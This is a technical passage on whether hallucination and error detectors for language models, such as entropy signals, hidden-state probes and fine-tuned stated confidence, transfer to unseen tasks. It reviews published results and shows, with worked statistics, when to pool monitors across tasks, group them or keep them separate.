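A model can also repeat a wrong answer because its source document is faulty. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) compared errors caused by missing knowledge with errors that conflict with the text in the prompt. Across six models, semantic entropy was the best method for detecting errors from missing knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different one each time. But on passages that contradict themselves, its AUROC for Qwen 2.5 7B was only 0.469. A model given such a passage may pick one of the conflicting statements and repeat it in every sample.

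A signal that combines token probabilities with the attention paid to the prompt reached 0.722 on the same passages. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. Hajji and colleagues chose one of the signal's settings using the benchmarks they then reported, which favours it somewhat, but trying nine values is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.25. For tasks based on documents, changing the signal may therefore help more than training a separate monitor on semantic entropy.

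The direction of a signal can also depend on the kind of error. For *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) wrote right and wrong answers themselves and recorded how a Llama model processed them. One of their signals, which measures how widely the tokens' hidden states are spread, detected wrong numbers with an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication, 0.69 in dates and 0.53 in counting, using the best layer for each. But for answers that repeated themselves with conflicting numbers, its AUROC was below 0.05 in all three subjects. The signal separated these answers from correct ones almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, probably because repetitive text produces similar hidden states. If one task has mostly wrong numbers and another mostly repetitive answers, the signal could point in opposite directions on the two tasks even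 though it responds consistently to each kind of error.

Yeats and colleagues also show that a signal can seem not to transfer between tasks simply because its usual level differs between them. With the three subjects merged, the AUROC for wrong numbers was only 0.57, largely for this reason. When they compared each answer with copies in which they had slightly changed the number, the merged AUROC for the smallest errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method depends on knowing which part of the answer to change, so it suits numerical answers better than summaries. Before grouping tasks, a developer should check whether a correction like this removes the differences.

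### The software around an agent

Using tools can change an agent's uncertainty signal as well as its answer. Zhou and colleagues recorded the token entropy of two models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, while the models worked on mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its output, whether the run ended with a right or wrong answer. This is probably because a model can copy a number from a calculation with little uncertainty, even if it ran the wrong calculation.

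Some long, wrong answers that the models produced without tools also had low entropy, so the results don't establish that the link between entropy and error reverses when a model works with tools. They do show that a fall in entropy after a tool call is poor evidence of success, though a monitor developed on answers without tools could easily treat it as such.

An agent's framework can also change how often the model is wrong. On five benchmarks, all three frameworks that Zhou and colleagues tested made Qwen less accurate than it was on its own, while one made Gemma more accurate on all five. When the error rate changes, the monitor may need recalibrating even if the slope stays the same. The developer should therefore treat each combination of task and framework as a separate unit, and include the framework as a moderator if there are enough combinations to test it.

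## Testing a pooled detector on tasks it has not seen

A meta-analysis is enough to predict how well a raw signal such as token entropy will detect errors on a similar task. A trained monitor may also have learned quirks of its training tasks, which the leave-one-task-out test checks for. The developer trains the monitor on all tasks but one, then measures how well it finds errors on the task left out.

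### Running the test

1. Set aside every output from one task, including unlabelled outputs that might help to set a scale.
2. Train the monitor on the other tasks, with a cap on the number of outputs from each so that the largest task does not dominate.
3. Choose the layer, the strength of regularisation and any other settings on the training tasks alone. One way is to leave out each training task in turn and keep the settings that do best on average.
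4. Freeze the monitor, score the held-out outputs, and compute the logit AUROC, the slope and the intercept with bootstrapped standard errors.
5. Return the task to the pool and repeat with the next one.

With 20 tasks and ten candidate layers, step 3 takes 20 × 19 × 10 = 3,800 fits. This takes little compute for a linear probe, but fine-tuning a large model that many times would take far too much, so a developer whose monitor requires fine-tuning may have to choose the settings in advance.

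Choosing a detector's settings on the held-out task leaks information about that task into the test, even when the detector has few trained parts. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested ReDeEP, which compares a model's use of a supplied document with its use of stored knowledge. On the Dolly dataset, ReDeEP's AUROC for Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on another dataset, RAGTruth.

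### What to compare the held-out score with

A held-out AUROC of 0.65 is hard to interpret by itself. The most useful comparison is with a target-task probe, which has the same design but is trained on labels from the held-out task. If the target-task probe reaches 0.80, the activations contain information that the pooled probe does not use. If it reaches only 0.66, pooling has barely reduced performance, and the developer needs a better signal.

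The developer should also try a signal that needs no training, such as the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and scored them by prediction rejection ratio, where 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden-state probe trained without the test dataset scored 0.46, while the probability of the whole answer scored 0.57.

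A probe given only surface features, such as answer length or prompt format, shows how well a detector could score with a simple shortcut. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags all business descriptions and nothing else. Its AUROC on the merged data was 0.71, against 0.73 for ReDeEP and 0.70 for a hidden-state probe. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58.

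A leave-one-task-out test removes this shortcut because all the held-out outputs come from one task. But answer length and the option a model picks in a multiple-choice test still vary within a task, so the surface-feature probe should go through the same five steps as the real probe.

### Datasets that share material

Benchmarks often reuse each other's questions and documents. The English questions in MKQA, a multilingual benchmark, come from Natural Questions, so a developer who trained a monitor on Natural Questions and held out MKQA would be testing it on questions it had already seen. RAGTruth takes some of its news articles from CNN/Daily Mail, itself a summarisation dataset. A search for identical text will miss translations and rewordings, so the developer should also trace where each dataset came from and compare questions by meaning. All versions of a question or document have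 to stay on the same side of the train-test split.

Two datasets can also be similar without sharing any items. TriviaQA and Natural Questions both consist mostly of short factual questions, so training the monitor on one and testing it on the other shows how well it works on a new dataset of a familiar kind. To learn how well it works on a new kind of task, the developer has to leave all datasets of that kind out of training. Both results are useful because users' requests will differ from the training data in both ways.

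### Returning the results to the random-effects model

If held-out effects replace ordinary task effects in the random-effects model, the prediction interval applies to the pooled monitor on a task it has never seen. Ha and Vo (2025) report enough detail in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* to try this. They trained probes on one middle layer of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using three multiple-choice datasets and three with short written answers. For each dataset, they also trained a probe on the other two datasets with the same answer format. The table gives the AUROCs.

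| Test dataset | Skill | Llama 2, own labels | Llama 2, held out | Mistral, own labels | Mistral, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Facts | 0.718 | 0.682 | 0.762 | 0.738 |
| RACE | Reading | 0.746 | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.727 |
| SWAG | Common sense | 0.776 | 0.548 | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 0.796 | 0.659 | 0.820 | 0.707 |
| SQuAD | Reading | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.828 | 0.780 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.855 | 0.588 |

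With about 2,000 test answers per dataset, sampling noise accounts for little of the spread in AUROC across datasets. The between-dataset standard deviation, τ, is about 0.3 on the logit scale for both models. The average held-out AUROC is 0.65 for Llama 2, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.44 to 0.82 on 5 degrees of freedom. For Mistral, the average is 0.71, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.85. A developer who wanted an AUROC of at least 0.65 on the next task could not count on getting it with either model.

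The drop in performance from pooling varies just as much. The detector's score for Mistral falls by 0.02 on MMLU and by 0.27 on Winogrande. Detectors seem to transfer between factual and reading tasks, but not to either commonsense dataset. Adding training data can even make a probe worse. A Mistral probe trained on SQuAD alone scored 0.623 on Winogrande, and adding TriviaQA to its training data lowered that to 0.588.

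These intervals need more caution than those for a raw signal. Each held-out score comes from a different monitor, so the analysis describes a training method rather than one frozen monitor. The scores are also not independent, because each dataset helps train the monitors for two of the others. With 20 tasks, any two training sets would share 18 tasks. A developer with enough tasks can avoid the problem by training once on half of them and running the meta-analysis on the rest.

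### Evidence for a shared direction

Researchers disagree about whether a model's activations separate correct answers from incorrect ones in the same way on every task. The most optimistic result comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which looked for a single flat boundary in activation space between correct and incorrect answers. The study trained linear probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, then tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

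For Llama 2 7B, the best probe classified 70% of the held-out examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether the answer was correct gave 65%, and a cut-off on the answer's probability gave 61%. More varied training data helped a lot. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 54% on the eight datasets, while the same kind of probe trained on all 41 training datasets averaged 69%. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800 from each.

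Results again vary widely around the average, from 59% on Natural Questions to 83% on science questions. Treating the eight datasets as studies in a meta-analysis gives a prediction interval of roughly 50% to 90%, so the detector could fail on a new dataset or do very well. Even this interval is too narrow, because the eight datasets represent only three kinds of task.

The way Liu and colleagues obtained wrong answers is a bigger concern. For most of the text-generation datasets, they used the reference as the correct answer and had GPT-4 write a convincing false one. A probe could score well by recognising GPT-4's style, and that skill would transfer between tasks even though it has nothing to do with truth. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, a probe with access to the dataset's own labels reached 96% and a fine-tuned model reached 99%, which is suspiciously high for errors that are supposed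 to be hard to spot. GPT-4's style cannot explain all the results, because the sentence-completion datasets came with their own wrong options and the probe still scored 73%, 60% and 71% on them. But none of these figures measures how well the probe detects the model's own mistakes.

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's and Qwen3 8B's own answers to questions in French, then tested it on the same datasets in other languages. The table gives their results for Qwen on MKQA, with the probe reading the last token of the answer. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers.

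| Language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe for that language | Calibration error, French probe | Calibration error, probe for that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The French probe ranks Spanish answers almost as well as a Spanish probe does, but its probabilities are much less accurate, which AUROC alone would not show. On open-ended questions adapted from MMLU, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.04 for the same three languages. Changing the language does not change the subject matter, answer format or labelling rule, so this is a milder test of transfer than moving from trivia to arithmetic.

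### Evidence against it

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, using Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes transferred among the factual datasets but failed on most other pairs. When probes were trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially every time. A more flexible detector, with 16 small networks and a mechanism that sends each input to the most suitable ones, did no better on new tasks than the linear probe.

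Azizian and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to differences in the probes' directions. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, and the list of weights defines a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine above 0.7. When they forced each probe to rely on few activations, most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the chosen activations. Probes with more similar directions also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation in how well they transferred.

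Calling these probes "orthogonal" overstates the results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the Qwen layer's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 are therefore partly aligned.

The loss of accuracy on new tasks matters in practice, whatever its cause. With the default threshold, the probes approved 34% of wrong answers on the held-out task on average, and in a fifth of the tests they approved 69% or more. A more cautious method of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but it also cut the share of correct answers approved from 52% to 24%.

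*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether classifiers based on individual neurons transfer between domains. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons were enough to predict hallucinations on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained similar classifiers in six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code), using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain the classifiers were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. It fell in every model, by between 0.160 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.294 (Phi-3.5-mini).

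Code contributes little to this gap. Even a classifier trained on code reached only 0.585 on code, so there was not much to transfer. Transfer between law and science was unusually good, averaging 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. For Mistral 7B, a classifier trained on law reached 0.873 on science, close to the science classifier's 0.929. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields depend on structured logical reasoning. But both datasets are also multiple-choice tests with several options, so the shared format could explain the result equally well.

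Some transfers had AUROCs far below 0.5. For Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this to mean that some neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. The average over all five models for the same pair was 0.508, so the other four must have averaged about 0.58. These extremes were also selected from 150 results, some based on as few as 26 answers. Answer bias is a simpler possible explanation. In a task with two possible answers, a model that overuses one of them is wrong more often when it gives that answer. A classifier could do well by detecting which answer the model chose, but that rule would be useless or reversed on a task with a different bias. A surface-feature probe that sees only the chosen answer would test this explanation.

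Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer. They trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD with Llama 2 7B, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55. Two features of the experiment may make transfer look worse than it is. First, people labelled the errors in RAGTruth and a language model labelled those in SQuAD, so the rule for what counts as an error changed along with the task. Second, several detectors' AUROCs almost equal their average recall on right and wrong answers, as they would if computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. Computed that way, a detector that calls every answer a hallucination gets exactly 0.5, however well its scores rank the answers. The hidden-state probe's AUROC does seem to be computed from its scores, and it was the highest of the five, but at 0.55 it is still very weak.

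### How much a partly shared direction would help

A simple model shows how much transfer to expect if tasks have part of a direction in common. Suppose that errors shift the activations by *d* standard deviations on every task, each task in its own direction, and that the noise is the same in all directions. If *a* is the cosine between a probe's direction and the held-out task's direction, the probe's AUROC on that task is Φ(*ad* / √2). If every pair of tasks has the same cosine *c*, a probe trained equally on *K* tasks has

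*a* = *c*√*K* / √(1 + (*K* − 1)*c*).

The table takes *c* as 0.25 and *d* as 2, for which a target-task probe would have an AUROC of 0.92.

| Training tasks | Cosine with the held-out direction | AUROC on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Averaging over many tasks cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they share. Probes trained on a single task can therefore transfer poorly to other tasks while a probe trained on a large mixture transfers usefully, which is roughly the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results. The pooled probe still never comes close to 0.92, because the part of the direction specific to the new task can't be learned from other tasks, however much data they provide.

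Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it fell only slightly short of seven separate probes, which does not fit this model. Under the model, seven perpendicular directions with equal noise would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70. Perhaps the activations behind maths answers hardly vary along the direction that separates right from wrong trivia answers, so adding that direction to the probe adds little noise on maths. If so, one probe can do well on every task in its training data and still fail on a new one, and a poor held-out score does not prove that the known tasks need separate monitors.

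Azizian and colleagues also observe that adding the weights of the seven separate probes works about as well as training on everything together, and they take this as a sign that the directions are perpendicular. But directions that partly agree would reinforce each other when added, and only opposing ones would cancel. The observation therefore rules out strong opposition between the tasks' directions but is little evidence of whether they overlap.

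### How far the new task is from the training tasks

Most of the disagreement arises because some studies test on tasks further from the training tasks than others do. Stacey and colleagues varied this distance while keeping the probe and the number of training examples (1,800) the same. Their short-answer results cover science questions, trivia and questions about a conversation or passage. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for a probe on a middle layer, a probe on the top layer, and the probability of the whole answer.

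| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, middle | Llama 3.1 8B, top | Gemma 2 9B, middle | Gemma 2 9B, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A mixture of other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
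| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| No training (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The mixture that includes the same task transfers best. Surprisingly, for the middle layer, several datasets from a different task are more useful than one dataset from the same task. A probe trained on a single dataset can learn that dataset's peculiarities, and variety seems to protect against this better than similarity does. Stacey and colleagues note that their settings also differ in answer length and difficulty, so distance is not the only thing that varies between them.

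On long answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 for both models with the dataset's own labels and at most 0.12 without them. The answer's probability was no better than chance there, so it cannot replace the probe. The drop depends partly on how the answers were labelled. These results use an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the long-answer probe for Llama scored 0.14 in most of the held-out settings, compared with 0.33 with the dataset's own labels. On short answers, the score for the mixture rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still work, so the activations do contain the information, but in a form that the transferred probe does not detect.

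Liu and colleagues' probes beat the answer's probability on new tasks, but almost none of Stacey and colleagues' probes did. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy at a cut-off chosen on other tasks, which puts raw probability at a disadvantage because its usual level depends on the task. They also measured the probability of text that the model had not written. The answer's probability is probably a better guide to errors when the model wrote the answer itself. A monitor has to find the model's own mistakes, so Stacey and colleagues' newer comparison is closer to actual use.

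The rest of the evidence fairly consistently suggests that a detector transfers well when only the language or the source of the questions changes, moderately well when it was trained on many kinds of task, and poorly when it was trained on a single task and tested on an unrelated one. This would explain why earlier claims conflict. Stacey and colleagues surveyed previous work on probes and found that no two papers used the same combination of test datasets and that 54% of them tested only one type of change.

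### What improves transfer

Several design choices that make little difference on familiar tasks matter a great deal on new ones. Stacey and colleagues tested some of these in a smaller set of experiments, averaging results over Llama and Gemma. Moving the probe from the last layer to a middle one raised the score on the training distribution from 0.52 to 0.58, and the score after training on a different task from −0.05 to 0.25. Averaging activations over all the answer's tokens, instead of using only the last, changed the score on the training distribution by 0.01 but raised the score after training on a different task from 0.09 to 0.25. A developer who tested only on familiar tasks would miss this benefit. Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and final token for their main results, so they may have underestimated what a better probe could do, although probes at three-quarters of the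 model's depth gave them similar results.

The choice of features has a comparable effect. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 feature sets on seven datasets and five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Raw hidden states and attention patterns were among the best on familiar datasets but lost much of their lead on new ones. Compressed features, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens or a measure of how widely the hidden states spread, held up better. Compression removes detail that helps on one dataset, but it also removes much of what would mislead the probe on another.

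The two studies disagree about how probe complexity affects transfer. Srey and colleagues found that larger probes usually transferred worse than linear ones. Stacey and colleagues found little difference between designs, except that linear probes were sometimes less reliable, depending on how they were trained. Since neither study found a benefit from the newest and most elaborate designs, it is better to work on the features and the training tasks.

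To improve transfer, Ha and Vo added features that mean much the same on every task, giving the probe four or five token probabilities and entropies alongside the 4,096 activations. The held-out AUROC rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset described above, including from 0.659 to 0.776 for TriviaQA on Llama 2. The average rose from 0.65 to 0.69 for Llama 2 and from 0.71 to 0.74 for Mistral.

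Fitting the random-effects model to these scores gives less encouraging results. Mistral's prediction interval moves up from 0.51–0.85 to 0.55–0.87. Llama 2's widens from 0.44–0.82 to 0.39–0.88, because the added features helped most where transfer was already working and did nothing for SWAG. A probe's weights are based on the training tasks, which don't reveal which features will still be useful on other tasks. On SWAG, the Llama 2 probe gave more weight to some activations than to any of the added features. Keeping only the 300 most informative activations usually made the added features more helpful, but not for Llama 2 on the multiple-choice datasets.

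Stacey and colleagues extended this idea with a detector that relies less on the probe and more on the answer's probability as inputs get further from the training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar datasets and 0.61 on the nearest new ones, better than either the probe or the probability alone. On more distant datasets it scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone, so its main benefit is keeping the probe from making detection worse. It did not work for long answers, where the probability is uninformative. It also ranks each output against the rest of the test set, whereas a deployed monitor receives outputs one at a time.

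Labels are more useful when they are spread over more tasks. Liu and colleagues found that ten examples per dataset were nearly enough. Srey and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 128 to 256 examples on familiar datasets, and Stacey and colleagues reached similar conclusions with two or four times as much training data.

Srey and colleagues also ran the most demanding transfer test, training probes on short benchmark answers and applying them to individual claims in long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. On average, the better probes were about as good as methods that need no training, including some that sample five answers. On Qwen3 8B they were among the best methods, but on Gemma and Llama the untrained methods were often equal or better, and in some subjects the probes were close to guessing. An operator who has no labels yet can start with these probes, but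 should also run an untrained method for comparison.

### Stated confidence, larger models and reasoning

Models can also be trained to state their confidence in words. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and converted that rate into the accuracy that usually went with it. They then fine-tuned the model to state that accuracy along with its most common answer.

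After fine-tuning, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence rose by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training domains. For school maths, it rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Fine-tuning on general knowledge, maths and trivia together brought similar improvements in all three, with little sign that the domains interfered with each other. Joint training also did little harm in Azizian and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4.1-mini improved less on medical, legal and misconception questions, which were not part of the training.

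The fine-tuned models generalized less well across question formats. Training a model to rate its confidence in one answer did not reliably improve its ability to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and vice versa. Training on both kinds of judgement brought broader gains. The way a monitor asks for confidence is therefore part of the task definition, and results from a held-out test with one wording may not apply to another.

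All of these experiments except Steyvers and colleagues' used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. There is only weak evidence on how model size affects the results. Liu and colleagues' best probe scored 70% on Llama 2 7B and 74% on the 13B version, but 77% on Mistral 7B, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as size. Vaddi and Vaddi found no steady trend between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

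How much a model reasons before answering can also affect a probe's performance. Srey and colleagues asked models for a direct answer, a one-sentence explanation or a longer chain of reasoning. Probes generally did worst with the one-sentence explanation, and longer reasoning partly restored their performance. The effect depended on the features and the model. For Gemma on competition maths, reasoning improved both the answers and the probe's performance. A developer who turns on a model's reasoning mode should therefore treat the results as a new set of tasks and repeat the held-out test.

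## Choosing between one monitor, grouped monitors and separate ones

If a new task has few labels, a pooled monitor that loses accuracy on it can still beat a monitor trained on that task alone. For a monitor with one signal, the developer can calculate how many labels a task needs before training on its own data works better than pooling.

### When a task's own labels are enough

Suppose the developer adds a seventh task to the six invented ones. Without labels, the best guess for its slope is the average, 0.65. The expected squared error of that guess is the between-task variance plus the variance of the average, or 0.217 + 0.038 = 0.255. With labels, the developer can fit a slope to the new task instead, and the expected squared error is the sampling variance *s*². The task's own slope is therefore better when

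*s*² < τ² + SE².

Sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels. In the earlier examples, half the outputs were wrong, and reaching a standard error of 0.10 took about 400 labels. If only about 11% are wrong, it takes about 1,000, so *n* labels give a sampling variance of roughly 10/*n*. The break-even point is then 10 / 0.255, or about 40 labels. The table repeats the calculation for other values of τ², with six existing tasks of 1,000 labels each.

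| τ² | Expected squared error of the average slope | Break-even number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0017 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 750 |
| 0.08 | 0.095 | 105 |
| 0.217 | 0.255 | 39 |
| 1.36 | 1.59 | 6 |

If the tasks do not differ at all, the new task needs as many labels as the other six have together. In the example, the 95% interval for τ² runs from 0.08 to 1.36, so the break-even point could lie anywhere from 6 to 105 labels. A developer with 1,000 labels would make the same choice throughout that range.

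The lowest figures are too optimistic. Forty labels from a task with an 11% error rate contain four or five errors, and a logistic slope fitted to so few can be far off or even infinite. The calculation also measures error in the slope, and in a one-signal monitor that error affects the probabilities more than the ranking.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, derived a similar threshold for a different choice. They compared one model trained on merged studies with an average of models trained on each study, and asked which predicts better in a new study. For linear regression with one normally distributed predictor and many studies of equal size, the average wins once the between-study variance exceeds

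σ² / ((*n* − 2)*v*),

where σ² is the residual variance, *v* the variance of the predictor and *n* the size of each study. This is the expected sampling variance of a slope fitted to one study. The break-even point for the seventh task approaches the same value as the number of tasks grows, because the variance of the average then disappears. A developer can therefore compare τ² with one task's sampling variance in both situations.

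Guan and colleagues tried their threshold on predictions of cholesterol from gut bacteria. When they split one Chinese study into parts, the estimated variance was far below the threshold and merging gave better predictions. When they trained on a Chinese and a European study, the estimate was above the threshold (336 against 232) and averaging gave better predictions. Both results fit the theory, but two studies are too few to estimate between-study variance well, and the test set for the second comparison came from only 13 patients. In their simulations, all the methods predicted poorly when studies differed a lot, so averaging separate monitors does not overcome large differences between tasks.

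### Monitors with thousands of inputs

A hidden-state probe has a weight for every activation it reads, and the errors in those weights add up. Suppose a probe has 4,096 uncorrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the pooled probe's weights have a total squared error of 0.255 on the new task. Weights fitted to *n* labels from the new task alone have a total squared error of 4,096 × 10/*n*, so the break-even point rises from 40 labels to about 160,000.

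Real probes need far fewer labels, because activations are strongly correlated and developers penalise large weights. Developers can also reduce the number of inputs. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes projecting between 2,048 and 5,120 activations onto their *k* main directions of variation, which leaves *k* + 1 numbers to fit. With 50 directions, the same calculation gives about 2,000 labels. Finding the directions requires no labels, but the projection discards any error signal that lies outside them.

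According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, most of the signal lies along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. Estimating how the activations vary together is the hard part, because 4,096 inputs have more than eight million variances and covariances. A classifier that simplifies this estimate closed about 73% of the performance gap between using one direction and using all of them. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs.

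The number of labels a detector needs varies widely across published work. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) retrained a whole language model, DeBERTa, as a detector. Its F1 score was 0.01 with 2,100 labelled examples, 0.70 with 5,300 and 0.95 with 21,000. A score of 0.01 means the detector caught almost no hallucinations, which may reflect a failed training run as well as a shortage of labels. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.936 from only 50 right and 50 wrong tokens, for a model that answers questions about images. That detector uses features designed for the problem, so it has little left to learn. A developer can find how many labels a particular monitor needs by training it on 50, 100, 200 and more labels from a known task and noting where it overtakes the pooled monitor.

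### Partial pooling as a weighted compromise

The developer does not have to choose between the average slope and the task's own. Suppose the new task has 40 labels and a fitted slope of 0.10. Its sampling variance is 0.25, almost the same as the 0.255 for the average. Partial pooling weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the task's own slope gets

0.255 / (0.255 + 0.25) = 50.5%

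of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.37. Its expected squared error is 0.126, half that of either estimate alone.

| Labels | Squared error, own slope | Weight on own slope, τ² = 0.217 | Squared error, partial pooling | Weight on own slope, τ² = 0.01 | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.126 | 5% | 0.0127 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 72% | 0.072 | 12% | 0.0118 |
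| 400 | 0.025 | 91% | 0.023 | 35% | 0.0087 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 96% | 0.010 | 57% | 0.0057 |

When tasks differ a lot, partial pooling helps most with small label sets and makes almost no difference at 1,000 labels, but it nearly halves the error at 1,000 when tasks are similar. Even with partial pooling, an estimate of 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.36 leaves a 15% chance that the signal is reversed on the new task.

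Ren, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-study Learning for Generalist and Specialist Predictions*, distinguish a generalist model, meant for unseen studies, from a specialist model for a study already in the data. A developer may well need both. In their simplest example, two studies each estimate a mean from *n* observations with a variance of 1, and the true means vary between studies with variance σ². For a third study, the prediction gives the two means equal weight. For the next observation in one of the two studies, that study's own mean gets the weight

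(*n* + 1/(2σ²)) / (*n* + 1/σ²).

If σ² is 0.1, the weight is 75% with 10 observations and 95% with 100.

A developer can easily make the mistake of training a monitor on the new task and then using the same labels to decide how to blend it with the pooled one. In Ren and colleagues' example, this procedure always gives the task's own model all the weight, because that model has already been fitted to those observations. The developer needs to choose the blend using labels that weren't used to fit either monitor.

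### Hierarchical regression and shared features

Hierarchical logistic regression does the partial pooling and the fitting in one step. For an output with signal *x* in task *i*,

log-odds of error = αᵢ + βᵢ*x*,

where the intercepts αᵢ and the slopes βᵢ each follow a normal distribution across tasks. The model estimates the two averages, the two between-task variances and every task's own values together. It works directly with right and wrong outputs, so even a task with no errors among its labels contributes information, although a separate fit would fail there.

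Intercepts and slopes can be pooled across tasks to different degrees. Error rates of 5% and 40% differ by 2.5 in log-odds, so intercepts often vary more between tasks than slopes do. If the intercepts had a between-task variance of 1 and the same sampling variance as the slopes, a task with 40 labels would give its own data about 82% of the weight in estimating its intercept, but half in estimating its slope.

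The developer also has to decide what counts as a group in the hierarchy. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrected the stated confidence of small models with a number that makes confidences more or less extreme. Over 14 pairs of model and task, the average calibration error was 0.157 with one correction for all pairs, 0.155 with one per task and 0.072 with one per pair. Grouping by task alone barely reduced the error. The comparison leaves out one correction per model, so part or all of the gain from correcting each pair separately could come from separating the models.

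Guan and colleagues note that such hierarchical models become hard to fit as the number of inputs grows. They suit a monitor with a handful of signals better than a probe with thousands. For a probe, a developer can fit the new task's weights with a penalty on their distance from the pooled probe's weights, which keeps the weights close to the pooled ones when the task has few labels. The developer can also learn a small set of features from all tasks together and give each task its own final layer. If the shared part reduces 4,096 activations to 20 features, a new task needs only 21 numbers of its own. Both designs follow the same reasoning as partial pooling, but the shared features will help a new task only if they capture its errors.

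### Routers and misrouted inputs

In a form-filling product, the page the user is on may show which monitor to apply. A general chatbot with separate monitors needs a router, a classifier that uses the prompt or the model's activations to pick a monitor.

| Design | Needed to score an output | Failure on a misidentified or unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled monitor | The signal only | Wrong probabilities or a reversed ranking on tasks far from the average |
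| Hierarchical regression | The signal and the task's name | Another task's intercept and slope; for an unknown task, the averages |
| Shared features, separate final layers | The activations and the task's name | The wrong weights on the features; no final layer for an unknown task |
| Separate monitors with a router | The signal and the router's choice | A score from the wrong monitor, with no warning |
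| Soft router | The signal and whatever the router reads | A blend in which the wrong monitor may dominate |

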